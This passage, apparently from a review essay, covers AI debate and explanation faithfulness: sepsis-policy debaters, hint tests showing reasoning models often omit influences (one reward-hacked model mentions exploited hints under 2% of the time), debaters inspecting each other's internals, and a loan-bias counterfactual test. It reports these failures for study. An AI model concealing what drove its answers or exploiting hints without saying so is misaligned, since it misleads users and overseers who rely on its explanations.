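| By a debater supporting the clinician's treatment | nearly 90% |
| By a debater trained through debate and a hostile opponent, three each | about 85% |
| By a debater trained alone and a hostile opponent, three each | 38% |

The last two rows give the best evidence that training against an opponent matters. A debater trained alone learned to choose values that convinced the judge, but an opponent could reverse most of the verdicts by adding three more values. Debaters trained through debate learned to choose values that withstood these additions. The debater trained alone did even worse when it took turns with the opponent, so turn-taking alone does not explain the advantage of the debaters trained through debate.

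### Performance and justifiability

When the two policies chose different treatments, the judge strongly favoured the one trained with debate rewards. When λ was raised from 0.25 to 1, the policies agreed in 35% of cases instead of 49%, and the judge favoured the debate-trained policy more often when they disagreed.

Sukovic and Radanovic report that this hardly reduced medical performance, although they describe a trade-off and advise developers to choose λ carefully. Even a policy trained only on debate rewards remained competitive. That is partly to be expected, because the judge had learned to prefer clinicians' treatments. A policy could therefore win debates largely by imitating clinicians, and about 94% of the patients in the records had survived.

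The medical results are also estimates, since no patient received treatment based on these policies' recommendations. The researchers estimated how well the policies would have performed from past cases, giving more weight to those in which the clinician's treatment was close to what the policy would have recommended.

Policies trained with a judge that saw all 44 values agreed with clinicians about as often as policies trained with six-value debates. The debaters therefore seem to have found most of the evidence that mattered to the judge, which could be useful to a doctor with little time. But the policies trained with all 44 values performed somewhat better medically, especially when the debate reward counted for more.

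### Evidence that the policy may not have used

The sepsis debaters could see the patient's record and the treatment they had to defend, but not the policy's internal calculations. They chose whichever values from the record would persuade the judge. Suppose the policy gives a man more fluid because he is a man, and the debater defending that dose cites his low blood pressure and fast heart rate. If those values support the larger dose, a doctor may reasonably accept it without learning that the policy would have given less fluid to a woman with the same values.

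The debate reward discourages a treatment only if that treatment loses debates, so a policy can still select treatments for bad reasons as long as the treatments are defensible. This training therefore makes decisions easier to justify, but it does not make the justification a faithful explanation of why the policy selected the treatment.

SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, so its list is meant to describe what influenced the policy, while the debaters' list is meant to persuade the judge. The debaters scored higher than SHAP on persuasion, which they had trained for, but that is no reason to think they described the policy better.

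### Do language models state what changed their answers?

A language model can put its reasons into words, and many newer models write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the stated reasoning ought to mention the hint.

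Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to two models. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in only 25% of the cases where they had influenced it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length doesn't indicate honesty. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

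Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. They acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, and a model's family and training mattered more than its size, so low faithfulness is not inevitable. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with people. This is worrying for anyone who asks a model to explain a decision they have already said they favour.

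Small differences between models mean little because researchers can disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young earlier classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. They may instead just leave it out of a short answer, along with most of their other reasoning. Either way, a person who receives only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

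Planted hints test only reasons the researchers thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the whole reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

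These models were answering questions, not debating. A debater has another reason to leave out an embarrassing influence, such as the user's apparent preference for an answer, because the opponent will use the admission against it.

### Letting debaters inspect each other

Irving told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he wanted to know both what a debater said and why it said it. One debater, Bob, might claim that the other, Alice, made an argument only because of some malicious thought. In an ordinary debate this accusation is useless, because Bob could make it whether or not it was true and the judge couldn't check. Irving suggested giving Bob tools to find the thought inside Alice's model and show it to the judge.

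He also worried that an advanced system's thoughts may be as hard to understand as its arguments, so people might need debate just to establish what a piece of internal evidence means. If Bob says a pattern of activity shows that Alice wants to mislead the judge, Alice can reply that the same pattern appears whenever she discusses lying. The judge then needs a way to settle the dispute, such as checking when else the pattern occurs.

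Visual debates come close to this idea because the players argue from features inside the classifier, but they inspect the classifier rather than each other. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) moved the whole debate inside one language model. They asked models whether claims were true or false and treated the models' internal states as the arguments.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. The researchers converted these lists into leanings towards "true" or "false", then calculated how the leanings affected one another. Let *s* be a state's own leaning, from −1 for false to 1 for true, and let *E* be the sum of the final leanings that feed into it. Its final leaning is

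tanh(*E*) + *s* × (1 − tanh|*E*|),

where tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. A state that leans slightly towards false, with *s* = −0.2, ends up at about 0.35, leaning towards true, if *E* is 0.5.

The verdicts calculated this way matched one model's up to 97% of the time. The model was more likely to be wrong when there was strong disagreement in the middle layers. This happened, for instance, when a model accepted the claim that J is the most common letter in English.

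The method leaves out only the final layer, so some of the high agreement may come from late states that already contain the decision. It also gives a person little to contest, because she may learn that the model's internal states conflicted over the letter J but not which considerations caused the conflict. Chen and colleagues call the arguments metaphorical, and no debater in their system inspects another or answers an objection.

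A different approach makes the written arguments determine the answer. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) combines a language model, which writes arguments for and against a claim and rates their strength, with a formal procedure that calculates the verdict from them. The paper reports accuracy comparable to other methods and calls the result faithfully explainable. A person can remove an argument and see how the verdict changes, but she still doesn't know why the model produced those arguments or rated some of them as strong. A bias could enter at that stage and remain hidden, even though the calculation is open to inspection.

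### The case for judging only the argument

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue that people should stop asking for an AI system's inner workings and ask instead for arguments and evidence that others can check. They point out that society already manages this way with people, even though nobody can observe the processes in another person's brain. They add that knowing how a model reached an answer does not establish that the answer is correct.

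Their system applies this to risk assessments written by a team of AI models. One program extracts the claims from an assessment, and a second maps the argument by classifying whether each claim supports, attacks or is unrelated to another. A user can add established facts, and the system marks any claim that a fact contradicts. It can then send those claims back to the models for revision.

This would make a long report easier to check, and it works no matter who wrote the report. But on a standard collection of short argumentative texts, the smaller program that the researchers use to classify claims found only about 70% of the attacks. The researchers also demonstrated fact-checking with facts chosen because they contradicted the report, so the demonstration doesn't measure how many errors the system would catch if nobody had picked out such facts beforehand.

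The map also contains only the criticisms that somebody made. The researchers had told the models to disagree when they had reason to, but the AI risk assessment still had 12 supporting links for every attack. A 2008 presidential debate between Barack Obama and John McCain had four. Models assigned to oppose each other might supply more of the missing criticism.

### A bad reason with a good defence

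Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who score at least 60. An applicant's debts, equal to 38% of her income, leave her with a score of 61. The model then deducts three points because her letter is informal, and the lender refuses her. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found in loan tests that tone could have such a hidden effect.

The lender tells her that her debts leave little room for another loan. This refusal meets the standard of a checkable argument. The 38% figure is correct, high debts do make missed payments more likely, and Cakar and Kristensson's system would find no fact that contradicts either claim. A debate about whether the lender should refuse her might also end in the lender's favour, since the case is close.

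Yet the lender would have approved someone with the same debts and a more formal letter. This gives the applicant a strong complaint about unequal treatment, but nothing in the lender's argument reveals it. Adding the other applicant's approval to the map as a fact would contradict a claim that the lender refuses everyone with debts of 38%. It would not contradict the more cautious claim that such debts are a risk, so the lender can keep its argument by wording it carefully.

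The comparison with people supports Cakar and Kristensson less than it seems to. In the interview, Irving described an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names received significantly more replies than those with black-sounding names. An employer could probably have defended any one rejection by pointing to a real gap in the applicant's experience. The researchers exposed the discrimination by comparing replies to the same qualifications under different names. People cannot see inside one another's heads, which is a reason to run such tests rather than rely on their arguments alone.

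The test is easier to run on an AI system because a lender can run the same model on the same application twice, while an employer can't forget a résumé and read it again with a different name. The applicant's debater could claim that the model would have approved her application if her letter had been formal. The judge could have someone rewrite the letter formally without changing its content, then run the model again to see whether the decision changed. The result would settle the dispute, as a revealed pixel did in the image games, and the judge would not have to understand the model's internal states.

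The lender would have to give the debaters access to its model, and somebody would first have to suspect that the tone affected the decision. An opponent who is rewarded for finding a hidden influence has a reason to try many such changes. Internal features could suggest which changes to try first, even if they are too unclear to persuade a judge on their own.

A doctor deciding whether to give the dose that a sepsis policy recommends may need only a good argument for it, because she mainly wants to know whether it will help this patient. The refused applicant needs more, because European law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data. A debate can help provide that explanation only if the debaters can test the model itself.
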